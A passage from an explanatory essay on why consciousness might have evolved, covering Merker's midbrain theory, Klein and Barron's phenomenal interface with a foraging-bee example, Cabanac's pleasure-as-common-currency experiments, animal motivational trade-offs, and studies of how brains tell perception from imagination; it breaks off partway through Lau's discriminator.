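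The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that such children are conscious only in the sense of being alive, awake and responsive to the world. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, calls this creature consciousness and distinguishes it from awareness of one's own mental states. He argues that Merker demonstrated only creature consciousness, because Merker's criterion was a primitive response to stimuli. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, likewise accepts that the midbrain is crucial if consciousness means being awake.

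"Primitive" is too weak a word for the behaviour of a child who learns to work a switch and is delighted when the toy lights up. But LeDoux's doubt, like Gutfreund's about the crows, doesn't depend on how clever the behaviour is, because he thinks the best evidence of experience is what people say about it, and these children can't tell us about theirs. Neither can any other animal, so by this standard Merker's evidence is no worse than the evidence for experience in other species. It shows that a human brainstem can coordinate senses, needs and actions with very little cortex, which is what his theory of decision-making requires. Concluding that the children feel pleasure requires the same inference from behaviour that we make about babies.

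In 2013 Merker changed his view of where experience occurs, placing its contents in the dorsal pulvinar rather than the colliculus. His reason was that the world we see has vivid colour, fine detail and depth, whereas cells in the colliculus respond to patches of colour without distinguishing hues and seem to carry little fine detail. The dorsal pulvinar is a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with many areas of the cortex. Merker suggests that it combines their uncertain results into a single best estimate of what is going on. In his revised account, the colliculus still picks the next place to look and supplies the point of view, but outside awareness.

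This revision makes the children harder to explain, because a pulvinar without a cortex would lose much of its normal input. Merker could say that they experience a simpler world. The revision also weakens the link between the framework and experience. If the colliculus can line up the senses, weigh them against needs and choose a target unconsciously, a common spatial framework is not enough for experience, even on Merker's own account.

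### The foraging bee

The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron keep Merker's basic idea but describe it more abstractly, so that it can apply to brains with no colliculus. They call their account phenomenal interface theory, and their main example is a honey bee looking for food.

The bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home, and avoid spiders and branches. How much a flower is worth to her depends on her own hunger and on what the colony lacks. A fixed order of priorities might put safety first even when the colony was starving. Each flight also changes what she can do next, because it uses energy and takes her somewhere else. She gets most of the benefit only when she returns to the hive, long after the decisions that led to it.

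Computer scientists have a name for this kind of task, a nonlinear multi-objective Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the present state and the chosen action determine how likely each next state is. The process is multi-objective if actions have several kinds of payoff, and nonlinear if adding up the payoffs with fixed weights does not always give the best choice. There may be no practical way to calculate an exact solution, but bees find solutions that are good enough. Klein and Barron divide the work into three steps:

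1. The bee combines what she senses, the state of her body and what she has learned about the value of things. From these she estimates the likely payoffs of each possible action.
2. She compares the estimates and picks one action.
3. After acting, she uses the result to correct her estimates.

In the first step, the phenomenal interface produces a value vector for each action *a* in a situation *s*. The vector lists expected payoffs, such as *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (food, safety). Producing it requires solving several problems at once. The bee can't tell where a flower is until she has allowed for her own movement, and she can't tell what reaching it is worth without knowing how hungry she is. The interface puts information about the flower, her movement and her hunger into a common framework. Merker sometimes describes this framework as a map, but Klein and Barron think it can take any form that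 lets the animal compare actions. They also think the interface makes evolution easier, because a lineage that gains a new sense organ or pair of limbs can connect it to the existing interface instead of solving the whole problem again.

In insects, they think, the interface consists of two connected parts of the brain. The central complex keeps track of direction. It uses efference copies to account for the insect's own turns, and it can hold a heading for a while after the insect loses sight of its landmark. Insects can also store the direction and length of paths they have travelled. The mushroom bodies learn the value of things. Chemical signals there depend on the state of the body, so the smell of food attracts a fruit fly only when the fly is hungry. Because the two parts are connected, what a bee has learned about a flower affects whether she turns towards it or away.

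Merker was more doubtful about insects. He noted in 2007 that an ant's body can survive without its brain and still carry out many complex behaviours when touched, which suggests that the brain does not fully control the ant's behaviour. But he also said that such an ant no longer responds to anything at a distance, and the interface is for dealing with distant things. Baran, Obidziński and Hohol (2025) warn in *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* that behaviour can look flexible when it comes from a set of specialised routines, so evidence that bees forage well doesn't show that they use one common framework. The connections between the central complex and the mushroom bodies are better evidence, though they don't show how general the framework is.

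### Why the payoffs stay separate

A list of payoffs keeps information that the bee would lose by giving each action a single score. Suppose the bee can go to one of three places. Patch A is full of nectar but has a spider on it, B is safe but empty, and C has some nectar and some shelter. Their value vectors, with made-up numbers in the order (food, safety), are A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4).

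Let *w* be the weight that the bee gives to food, somewhere between 0 and 1, so that safety gets 1 − *w*. The totals are then:

- A: 10*w*
- B: 10(1 − *w*)
- C: 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

The totals for A and B always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, while C always gets 4. A bee that chooses by weighted sum will therefore never go to C, however hungry or frightened she is, even though C is the only place that offers both food and safety. Changing the weights as she gets hungrier only moves her from B to A.

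A different rule ranks each place by its worse payoff. A and B then score 0 and C scores 4, so the bee goes to C.

The weighted sum would make sense if the bee could average her results. If she went to A half the time and B the other half, she would get (5, 5) on average, which beats C on both measures. But if she dies at A, she never gets to B. When a good result on one measure can't make up for a very bad result on another, the animal needs a rule that keeps the payoffs separate.

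The worse-payoff rule isn't always sensible either, since it would rank (4, 4) above (100, 3.9). Klein and Barron don't commit to any one rule. An animal might use different rules in different moods, or keep doing what it is doing unless it has a strong reason to stop. The example rules out only a scale that adds the payoffs with fixed or shifting weights. There could still be a single scale of good and bad, because the worse-payoff rule also gives each place one number.

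Klein and Barron use this point to exclude some simple animals. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a full stomach makes food less attractive, and different drives inhibit one another. Klein and Barron think these drives compete in parallel, roughly as in a weighted sum, without entering a common framework. If so, the worm integrates information but has no phenomenal interface.

### From the computation to experience

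A few lines of computer code could choose C, and no one would think the code felt anything. Klein and Barron assume that activity in some structure of this general kind is sufficient for experience, and then try to describe that structure. They do not claim to show why an interface should involve experience. They compare their approach with that of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who explained why some traits tend to be inherited together by proposing that their genes lie near each other on a chromosome. Morgan had to assume that chromosomes had something to do with heredity, but he did not need to know how they carried it.

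The comparison is fair up to a point, but Morgan could check his idea about chromosomes independently by breeding fruit flies and counting how many offspring inherited two traits together. No one can independently check whether a bee is having an experience. Klein and Barron rely instead on a resemblance between experience and the interface. Experience presents the world from a point of view, with things in it appearing attractive or threatening, and the interface similarly arranges the world around the animal and attaches values to what is there.

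Studies of people can provide stronger evidence than a resemblance, because people can report what they experience. Merker predicted that what a person is conscious of cannot change without involving the colliculus and the systems around it. He cites a brain-imaging study of an audiovisual illusion in which the colliculus was more active when people experienced the illusion than when the same stimuli didn't produce it. This links the colliculus to awareness, but it doesn't show that comparing actions in a common framework requires awareness. A more direct test would be whether people can combine an unseen object's position with their own posture and needs to make a new choice. If they could do this as well as people who saw the object, the interface would not explain why experience evolved.

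### Would a robot count?

The same difficulty is easier to see in robots. *Going Out of My Head* (Klein, Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the floor, updates the map as it moves and steers around the furniture. (This is the psychologist Stan Klein, not Colin Klein.) Klein and his colleagues think the first vertebrates were like this, detecting things and moving accordingly without being aware of anything.

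Klein and Barron agree that such a robot has no experience, so they have to say what it lacks. An engineer could give it several needs to balance, such as charging its battery, avoiding damage and cleaning the floor, and program it to calculate a value vector for each route and rank the routes by their worst payoff. It would then handle the bee's three patches as well as the bee does, so having too few needs doesn't seem to explain why the robot has no experience.

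Their answer is that experience depends on how a system solves the problem. It requires a particular process that turns the inputs into value vectors, which they call π, and a system that reached the same vectors by another process would not have experience. They note that artificial systems that learn from rewards mostly pass signals in one direction, whereas brains send signals back and forth and seem to need far fewer resources.

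No one yet knows what π is. Klein and Barron want a description of it that covers blind people as well as sighted ones, and insects as well as mammals, whose brains use very different circuits. The more abstract they make the description, the more likely it is that a robot will fit it too. They accept this, and say that whether any artificial system carries out π is an open question for research. Someone could exclude robots by adding that only living things can have experience, but the theory would then need to explain what life adds to the common framework.

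## Feelings and urges as a measure of value

A common framework lets an animal compare the payoffs of different actions, but only once those payoffs have values. The antelope has to decide whether it is thirsty enough to risk meeting a lion, but the inputs to that decision have no common unit. The saltiness of its blood is a concentration, the moving grass is a pattern of light, and the ache in its legs comes from chemical changes in muscle.

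Many researchers think that animals use feelings as a common unit for comparing different needs and dangers. Thirst, fear and tiredness are very different, but they are all unpleasant, and an animal that feels how unpleasant each one is can do whatever feels least bad overall. This would explain why pain, hunger, fear and pleasure belong to the same experience as colours and sounds. The antelope has a reason to walk to the pool only if it feels thirsty, and it has to see the pool to know which way to walk.

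### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac tested this idea on people. In *Pleasure the common currency*, Cabanac (1992) notes that an animal often can't do two things at once, so its brain must have some way of weighing one need against another. He proposes that the brain uses pleasure as the common measure, with displeasure counting as negative.

Pleasure is well suited to measuring value because it changes with the state of the body. A warm object feels pleasant to someone who is too cold and unpleasant to someone who is overheated, and food that tastes good to a hungry person loses its appeal when they are full. A person who follows these feelings will tend to do what the body needs without knowing its temperature or blood sugar.

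Cabanac's rule for conflicts is to add up the pleasures. Suppose one action raises an animal's pleasure from *a* to *A* but requires a second that lowers its pleasure from *B* to *b*. The animal will do both if *A* + *b* is greater than *a* + *B*. With made-up numbers, drinking might change the antelope's thirst from −6 to 0, while standing at the water's edge changes its fear from 0 to −4. The total improves from −6 to −4, so the antelope drinks. If the grass moves and the fear would now reach −9, drinking would lower the total to −9, so the antelope does better not to drink.

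In one experiment, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill at 3 km/h and gave separate ratings for the room temperature and the exercise at 25 combinations of temperature (5 to 25°C) and slope (0 to 24%). In other sessions, the researchers fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers settled on combinations where the sum of their earlier ratings was high. They cooled the room when the slope was steep and chose steeper slopes when the room was cold, so the heat they produced by climbing roughly matched the heat they lost.

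Cabanac also tested rewards unrelated to the body's needs. For *Money versus pain* (1986), he paid ten men to sit against a wall with no seat under them, which soon makes the thighs hurt. The pay ranged from 0.2 to about 7.8 French francs for every 20 seconds, and each rate was 2.5 times the one below it. The time the men held out increased with the logarithm of the pay, so each 2.5-fold increase in pay added about the same amount of time.

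In the most impressive experiment, twelve people rated how much they enjoyed playing a video game for an hour and, in a separate session, how unpleasant it was to sit in a room that cooled from 25 to 7°C. Then they played the game in the cooling room and could leave whenever they liked. Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when their two earlier ratings added up to zero, with unpleasantness counted as negative. The correlation between the predicted and actual times was about 0.98, though people stayed roughly five minutes longer than predicted. None of the bodily measurements, including heart rate and skin temperature, predicted when they would leave.

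No one had told these people how to match a unit of fun to a unit of cold, so the result is good evidence that they judged both on one scale. It is weaker evidence that the feeling itself made them leave. Their brains might have unconsciously worked out the value of staying and used it to produce both the ratings and the decision. The ratings would then predict the decision even if the feeling didn't cause it, just as a fuel gauge predicts when a car will stop without stopping it. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that Cabanac's proposal explains value-based choices but doesn't show that each one involves conscious pleasure.

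The problem is worse in animals, which can't give ratings. Cabanac and a colleague kept rats in a warm shelter with plenty of ordinary food and put much tastier food 16 metres away, in moving air at −15°C. The rats repeatedly ran out for short meals and ate up to half of that day's food in the cold, though some got frostbite on their ears and tails. Cabanac infers that the pleasure of eating outweighed the displeasure of the cold. But he measures pleasure in animals by what they choose, so using pleasure to explain the rats' choice is close to circular.

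### Feelings as reports on the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gives a fuller account of where the values come from. He distinguishes emotions from feelings. An emotion is a set of changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat and tense muscles, that the brain triggers in response to something important. A feeling is the experience of the body in that state. Thirst is likewise the experience of the body running short of water. The kidneys can conserve water automatically, but the animal has to find more. Thirst makes it aware of the shortage and gives it a reason to act.

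Damasio thinks these reports also help with decisions. If an option once ended badly, thinking about it again brings back some of the bodily state that followed, or the brain's imitation of that state. Damasio calls this a somatic marker. It lets a person discard bad options before working through the arguments.

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, and the man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the man agreed at once. He could reason well but couldn't tell when a consideration was too small to matter. Still, Damasio accepts that somatic markers can also work unconsciously, so the patient may have lost an unconscious guide as well as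 a felt one.

Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, argue that feelings first evolved as stand-ins for fitness, which is roughly an animal's contribution to the next generation. Natural selection favours whatever increases fitness, but no animal can observe its own fitness. An antelope can't work out how many descendants it will lose by skipping a drink, but it can feel thirsty. It feels thirsty in the right circumstances because ancestors whose feelings better matched their needs left more offspring.

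Moncoucy and colleagues contrast feelings with a peacock's tail, which signals the peacock's condition to peahens but not to the peacock itself. Thirst is a signal only to the animal that has it. It both represents the body's state as bad and urges the animal to change that state. The researchers add that such a signal is useless unless other systems in the brain can respond to it, so feelings and the systems that use them must have evolved together.

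Once animals had these feelings, they could pursue the feelings for their own sake. Sweetness probably encouraged our ancestors to eat energy-rich food, but people now eat sweets for the taste even when the sugar harms them. They also masturbate and parachute off cliffs for the feelings. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

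They use this to answer the objection that experience is a byproduct. They admit that an unconscious system could, in principle, signal value too. But they argue that we can't fully explain behaviour such as eating chocolate without mentioning the experience, because people eat it for the taste, not for the activity of their opioid receptors.

This argument is less convincing than their account of how feelings evolved. An animal with an unfelt reward signal would also eat too much sugar if sugar strengthened the signal and suddenly became abundant. Similarly, we can explain why moths circle lamps without supposing that they enjoy it. People who say they seek experiences may be right, but they can do so only once feelings exist, so this can't be why selection favoured feelings in the first place. Moncoucy and colleagues partly agree, since they think experience began as an adaptation and then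 became a runaway process.

### Can a planner act on facts alone?

Another argument tries to show that a reasoning animal must have feelings. Suppose the antelope has a planner, a system that can predict the results of different actions, and that the planner receives only facts: the antelope's blood is too salty, there is water 200 metres ahead, and the grass has just moved. The planner can work out that walking ahead would make the blood less salty, but these facts give it no reason to prefer less salty blood. Adding the fact that the antelope will otherwise die doesn't help, because the planner would then need a reason to prefer that the antelope live. Each further fact about cause and effect leaves the same problem, so facts of this kind alone never give the planner a reason to make the antelope move.

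This is the motivational regress. In the eighteenth century, David Hume similarly argued that reason alone can't move anyone to act. The regress ends only if the planner treats something as good or bad without needing a further reason. Feelings seem well suited to this, because someone in agony needs no other reason to want it to stop.

Evolution probably could not have given the planner a single goal instead, such as leaving as many descendants as possible. The planner would have to be extremely clever to work out from this goal when to drink and when to run, and its ancestors had to survive before any planner was that clever. Evolution works by modifying what animals already have, and they already had separate responses to thirst, injury and danger. It could turn these into signals that the planner had to take into account but could sometimes override.

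Some patients seem to have lost this kind of motivation. People with akinetic mutism, which often follows damage near the middle of the frontal lobes, are awake and may understand what others say, but they hardly speak or move. One woman who recovered said that she had been able to follow conversations but had not spoken because nothing mattered.

The obvious objection is that an unfelt value signal would stop the regress just as well. A chess program scores each position and picks moves that lead to high scores. It doesn't need a reason to prefer high scores, because its programmers built it to choose those moves. The antelope's planner could work similarly, with one number for thirst and another for danger. The regress shows that a chain of reasons has to end somewhere, but a planner only needs something to cause it to act, and its wiring can do that.

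An animal has many needs that conflict and change from hour to hour, whereas a chess program has one fixed goal set from outside. A defender of the regress argument can point to this difference, but an engineer could also give a robot vacuum cleaner several changing needs. The argument therefore explains why animals need valence, but not why valence should feel like anything.

As a last resort, the defender can say that when a signal matters to an animal in this way, the animal's feeling it is nothing extra. In *From chemistry to cognition*, Stibel (2026) argues for a view of this kind, on which experience is what it is like for an organism to settle its competing needs when its survival is at stake. If he is right, feeling is an inseparable part of that process, as contraction is of a heartbeat. But someone can accept the regress without accepting his view.

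Evidence about learning could help test whether value has to be felt. Fitch and colleagues argue that if an animal needs the painfulness of pain to learn to avoid the place where it was injured, then an otherwise identical animal without feelings would go back and be injured again. Moncoucy and colleagues cite experiments by Lina Skora and her colleagues, in which people failed to learn which actions would earn a reward when they weren't aware of the shapes that served as cues. These experiments suggest that people have to see a cue consciously to learn how to respond to it. They don't show that people have to feel its value, because the participants were unaware of the shapes, not of how good the reward felt.

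### Pain that does not matter

People with pain asymbolia can feel pain and say where it is, but they don't mind it. According to Moncoucy and colleagues, they show no distress, don't ask for the painful stimulus to stop and make little effort to protect themselves, even when it could do lasting damage. The usual cause is damage to the connections between the cingulate and the insula, two areas of the cortex that help make pain unpleasant, rather than a fault in the nerves that detect injury. Some people who have had surgery on the cingulate to relieve chronic pain describe something similar.

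Asymbolia shows that pain has at least two parts, a sensation and its unpleasantness, and that the unpleasantness provides most of the protection. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that without the unpleasantness, a person who had pulled away from one hot stove would have no reason to care about the next.

These patients do experience pain, so the case is a problem for the view that any kind of experience is enough to guide action. It also supports Moncoucy and colleagues less than it seems to, because the damage that removes the felt badness may also remove whatever unconscious processing of value the same areas carry out. Block found the same problem in arguments from blindsight. To show that the *feeling* of badness protects people, someone would have to find patients who had lost the feeling but whose brains still processed the value normally, and show that they neglected their injuries.

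### Urges and voluntary muscles

If feelings exist to settle conflicts between needs, we should feel only the conflicts that need settling. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella noticed such a pattern in *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005). You feel an urge to drop a hot dish when you carry it to the table, and an urge to breathe when you hold your breath under water. But you feel nothing when your pupils adjust to the light, although that adjustment also serves the body and can involve opposing influences, since bright light narrows the pupils and fear widens them.

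Morsella's explanation is that the muscles we use to move our hands and to breathe are skeletal muscles, which we can control voluntarily and which several brain systems can use for different purposes. One system would have you drop the dish to save your fingers while another would have you hold on to save your dinner, and your hands can't do both. Morsella thinks these systems can influence one another's plans for the muscles only through conscious experience. On his account, controlling smooth muscles, such as those in the pupils and the gut, doesn't require conscious experience because we have no competing plans for them.

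Conflict alone therefore doesn't make anything conscious. When a ventriloquist speaks, the sound comes from his mouth, but you see the dummy's mouth move. Your brain resolves the conflict by locating the voice at the dummy, and you never notice the conflict because it is about where the sound is, not what to do. Using skeletal muscle isn't enough either, as Merker's example of ordinary, unnoticed breathing shows.

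Morsella also stresses that we can resist an urge but can't switch it off. You can hold your breath for a while, but you can't decide not to want to breathe. This makes evolutionary sense, because an animal that could switch off its thirst at will might die of dehydration.

The pattern has exceptions. When you reach for a cup on a high shelf, your leg and back muscles have to help you stretch while keeping you from falling, and they usually do both without your feeling any conflict. Morsella could reply that reaching and balancing are parts of one plan. That is plausible, but without an independent way to count plans, he could easily explain away every exception like this. And even if the pattern holds in people, it shows which conflicts we feel, not that feeling them is the only way to resolve them.

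### Hermit crabs, bees and worms

Biologists have looked for the same kind of conflict in animals only distantly related to us. In a motivational trade-off, an animal weighs one motive against another and changes its behaviour as the stakes change. If it puts up with more pain for a better reward, it is not simply obeying a reflex.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and are vulnerable without them. Elwood and Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left when the shell came from a snail species they preferred. In a companion experiment, the shocks started weak and got stronger every few seconds. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a 2025 review, reports that crabs in preferred shells held out until an average of 17.7 volts, about 18% higher than the 14.99 volts for crabs in less preferred shells.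 Another review, *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, adds that crabs were less likely to leave if the water smelled of a predator.

*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) discusses these crabs together with bumblebees. The bees could choose between a feeder at room temperature and an uncomfortably hot one. When both held equally strong sugar solution, the bees overwhelmingly avoided the heat. When the hot feeder's solution was much stronger, most of them put up with the heat. They chose where to land before they could taste the sugar or feel the heat, so they must have been using what they had learned. In a follow-up with ten bees, the pattern continued even when the feeders were empty.

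But a worm can do something similar. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, behaves just as if it were weighing hunger against pain. If researchers put a harmful barrier of copper or concentrated fructose between the worm and a smell that usually means food, the worm is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or the worm hasn't eaten for a few hours.

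But researchers have traced the circuits, and some of these decisions need only three nerve cells, two that detect the competing stimuli and one that receives signals from both. The attractive smell pushes the worm forward, the fructose pushes it back, and the worm follows the stronger push. Hunger weakens the push from the fructose. Brown and Birch do not rule out that the worm is conscious, but they see no sign that it represents food or danger as things in the world, and nothing in the circuit gives us a reason to mention feeling.

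They conclude that a trade-off is evidence of experience only if the animal makes it in the right way. They describe several ways, some of which have felt and unfelt versions that can look alike from the outside. Two feelings might compete until one takes over the animal's attention, or two unconscious states might suppress each other with the same result. An animal might learn its habits from pleasure and pain, or from a reward signal it doesn't feel.

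Crabs are better candidates for experience than worms. A crab judges a shell's size, weight, fit and colour by sight, touch and memory. For a day after a shock, it is quicker to investigate other shells and move into them. Bees connect rewards and punishments with places and arbitrary visual signs. Brown and Birch say that the trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, crabs and bees have some of the features that would make experience more likely, and that those in nematodes have none. *When should we ascribe sentience to animals?* (2022) is more sceptical about crabs, because most animals gather, process and store information and could do so without sentience.

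People could provide a better test, because they can say what they feel. If they made trade-offs just as well when they felt neither the reward nor the harm, feeling would not be necessary for trade-offs. Brown and Birch don't know whether anyone has tried this. It would be hard, because researchers have no reliable way to make a pain unconscious while keeping its effects on motivation.

### One scale or several

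Cabanac's view requires a single scale of pleasure and displeasure. In support of it, he and Balaskó gave thirsty rats a sweetened drink at the end of a cold tunnel and varied the drink's sweetness and the tunnel's temperature. The rats drank gradually more as the drink got sweeter and the tunnel got warmer, rather than ignoring sweetness once the tunnel was cold enough. The researchers could predict how much the rats would drink at untested combinations.

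A smooth exchange like this doesn't prove that the brain contains a single scale. If an animal ranks options consistently, so that it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an observer can always assign each option a number that fits the ranking, though the numbers may correspond to nothing in the animal's head. Even the bee's worse-payoff rule, which keeps food and safety apart, would look like a single scale from outside. Inconsistent choices would count against a single scale, but Brown and Birch note that all animals make them in some situations, as the worms do when smells interfere with each other.

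Pain is a more serious problem for the idea that feelings measure value to help us compare options, because a person in severe pain can hardly think about anything else. In experiments, pain has made people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at remembering letters they saw a moment ago. People in pain also take more risks and care too much about stopping the present pain, even compared with future pain. Someone choosing between treatments would probably choose better by looking at a scan of the injury than by feeling its pain.

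One reply is that pain impairs careful deliberation but helps with an older, quicker kind of decision, in which the animal acts on its strongest feeling. Both kinds may compare options on the same scale of value, with pain distorting the values. Brown and Birch suggest a way to look for this distortion in bees. If present pain weighs more than remembered pain, a bee already sitting on the hot feeder should need more sugar to stay than it needed to land there.

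Stibel agrees that hunger, threat and tiredness must become comparable, but doesn't think they have to be reduced to one number. The brain might compare them on several measures, such as how urgent each need is, how confident the animal can be about it and how much it would take to stop the animal from acting. This fits ordinary experience better than Cabanac's single sum. Being slightly thirsty for hours and being terrified for a second might be equally bad overall, but they don't feel like two amounts of the same thing, and they call for different responses. But Stibel's theory is harder to test, because several adjustable measures can fit more patterns of choice than a single sum can.

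The disagreement affects which animals might have feelings. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) treats valence as a common currency that all conscious animals may share, though it can be richer in some than in others. One animal might constantly register small improvements and setbacks, while another responds only to large ones.

Grinde (2024), in *Consciousness Makes Sense in the Light of Evolution*, thinks far fewer animals use feelings to measure value. He dates this ability to the early amniotes, the common ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals, about 320 million years ago, and doubts that arthropods have it. He reasons that evolution could have given unconscious brains any ability we can program into a computer, and that feelings are the one thing we can't program. But the advantage he thinks feelings brought is the ability to weigh options by value,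 and we can program a computer to do that. By his own reasoning, unconscious brains could have done it too.

Stibel considers it unresolved whether insects have a shared currency. Here too, a set of specialised routines might be enough to explain how well they forage. In courting male fruit flies, for example, dopamine gradually suppresses the nerve cells that detect threats, so a fly that ignores danger late in courtship may not be weighing the danger against mating. The bees' choice between heat and sugar is better evidence of a shared currency, though it involves only one pair of motives.

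To find out, Stibel proposes training an animal on one conflict, such as food against heat, and then giving it a new one, such as food against a predator. Some of that learning should carry over if the animal had learned how much the food was worth in a currency that also covers danger, but it would have to start again if it had learned a separate rule for heat.

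## Telling what is seen from what is remembered or imagined

Before the antelope can weigh danger against thirst, it has to know whether there is any danger. It may see a lion in the grass, remember one from last week, or imagine one while planning its route to the water. It should run if it sees a lion, but if it runs from one it only remembers or imagines, it will miss a drink for no reason. If it mistakes a real lion for a memory, it may not run and could be killed.

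Some researchers think experience comes from the way brains solve this problem. They propose that the brain marks its sensory signals according to where they come from and how far to trust them, and that an animal experiences only the marked signals. The marks count as added signals, as feelings and urges do, because they accompany sensory data and affect how the animal uses it.

### Why the problem arises

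A brain with separate systems for seeing and imagining would never confuse the two, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* why this design would be wasteful. Someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it, but the answer is reliable only if the imagined couch turns as a real one would. A separate imagination system would therefore need its own copy of everything the visual system has learned about how things move. Copying only the picture of the couch would take less duplication, but it wouldn't work. The paper compares this to photographing the screen of a video game, where the photo records the state of play but the camera can't compute what happens next.

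It is more efficient to use the visual system for both seeing and imagining, and human brains largely do. Varun Wadia and his colleagues recorded from single nerve cells in people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, while these patients looked at objects and later imagined some of them. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the cells became active again during imagining, with similar responses. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) adds that a computer could tell seen objects from imagined ones using only a few of the cells. The visual system may therefore already contain the information the antelope needs, though nobody knows whether the rest of the brain uses it.

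The further ahead an animal plans, the more chances it has to confuse what it sees with what it imagines. A fish in murky water sees a predator only at close range and has to dart away at once. An antelope on open ground may have time to imagine several escape routes while it watches a lion.

Imagined scenes usually contain less detail than real ones, and imagining usually takes deliberate control, so the brain could use detail and control as cues to tell imagining from seeing. Dijkstra and colleagues argue that neither cue is enough. After food poisoning, for example, a person may need to imagine a new dish in fine detail to judge whether it is too similar to the one that made them ill. Images also come to mind without effort, and people exert control over what they see whenever they pay attention to something. The brain therefore has to combine several imperfect cues.

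### A threshold for reality

Suppose the brain uses only the strength of the signal. The strength averages 1 when the antelope imagines a lion and 2.5 when it sees one. In both cases, it varies randomly in a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The brain treats any signal above a certain threshold as real.

If both kinds of signal are equally common and both mistakes equally harmful, the best threshold is 1.75, halfway between the averages. Each average is 0.75 standard deviations from this threshold, and about 23% of a bell curve lies beyond that distance on each side. The antelope will therefore mistake about 23% of imagined lions for real ones, and the same share of real lions for imagined ones.

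Moving the threshold makes one mistake rarer but the other more common. At a threshold of 1, the antelope would miss only about 7% of real lions, but it would run from half of the lions it imagined. This might still be better for the antelope, since failing to notice a real lion is more dangerous than leaving without a drink.

An extra cue about the signal's source can reduce both mistakes at once. Suppose the brain also registers how little control it is exerting, on a scale with the same averages and spread, and the two readings vary independently. Adding the readings gives averages of 2 and 5 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A threshold at 3.5 is now 1.06 standard deviations from each average, and each mistake falls to about 14%. A cue that only tracked the signal's strength would not help. If the cue were perfect, the brain could ignore strength.

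### Experiments with imagined stripes

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. All of them mistook the pictures for products of their own imagination. This suggested that the brain discounts signals that match what a person intends to imagine, much as it uses efference copies to discount the effects of the body's own movements.

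Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this idea against two others. One was that people keep seeing and imagining entirely separate, so imagining has no effect on what they judge to be real. The other was that the signals from seeing and imagining add together.

Researchers asked people online to imagine tilted stripes while looking at flickering noise, and to rate how vivid the stripes were from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. The researchers then asked whether there had been stripes on the screen. They asked each person only once, because people who know that real stripes may appear start looking for them.

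Of the 272 participants, 41% of those shown stripes that matched what they were imagining said the stripes were real, compared with 25% of those shown stripes that didn't match. Perky's result would predict the opposite. In the matching group, those who judged the stripes real had also rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12 on average, against 2.16). Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that what people see and what they imagine add up to one signal, which people judge to be real if it is strong enough. In the antelope's case, an imagined lion of strength 1 and a faint real shape of strength 1 would each fall below the threshold of 1.75, but together they would pass it.

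The participants might have mistakenly rated the real stripes instead of the imagined ones, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 339 people and showed no stripes. Forty people still said there had been stripes, and they rated the vividness of their imagery 2.8 on average, compared with 2.29 for everyone else.

One result fits the theory less well. In the first experiment, people who mistook matching real stripes for imagined ones had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials than those who got it right. If everyone added up the signals and used the same threshold, people with vivid imagery should have been the most likely to say "real". Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set the threshold well. They also think the threshold depends on circumstances. Perky's participants had little reason to suspect a hidden projector, so they may have needed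 a stronger signal to believe a picture was there.

In 2025, Dijkstra and her colleagues published a brain-imaging study with a similar design. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination from reality*, 26 people looked for faint stripes in noise while imagining stripes tilted the same way or at right angles. Real stripes appeared half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a part of the visual system that helps people recognise objects and faces, predicted whether they judged the stripes to be real, even when they had only imagined them.

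Activity in the anterior insula rose along with activity in the fusiform gyrus. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that the researchers think the insula compares the fusiform signal with a threshold to decide whether something is real. So far the evidence is only a correlation. Dijkstra plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether this makes things seem more or less real. She points out that people don't believe in a pink elephant however vividly they imagine it, so plausibility probably matters too.

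These experiments show how people classify their experiences as seen or imagined, but someone who says "I only imagined the stripes" has still had an experience. A theory needs a further claim to explain why people have any experience at all.

### Lau's discriminator

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau goes further. In his theory, perceptual reality monitoring, this kind of sorting is what makes a signal conscious. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, starts from the fact that cells in the visual system fire for many reasons. They may fire because something is in view, or because the animal expects it or is holding it in memory. They also fire at random, and cells that respond to faces can fire as strongly by chance as when a face is there. An animal that trusted every signal would constantly believe in things that weren't there.

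Lau therefore proposes a mechanism between perception and belief, which he calls the discriminator. It works in four steps:

1. It picks up signals from sensory areas, except those that are too weak or brief or that have no connection to it.
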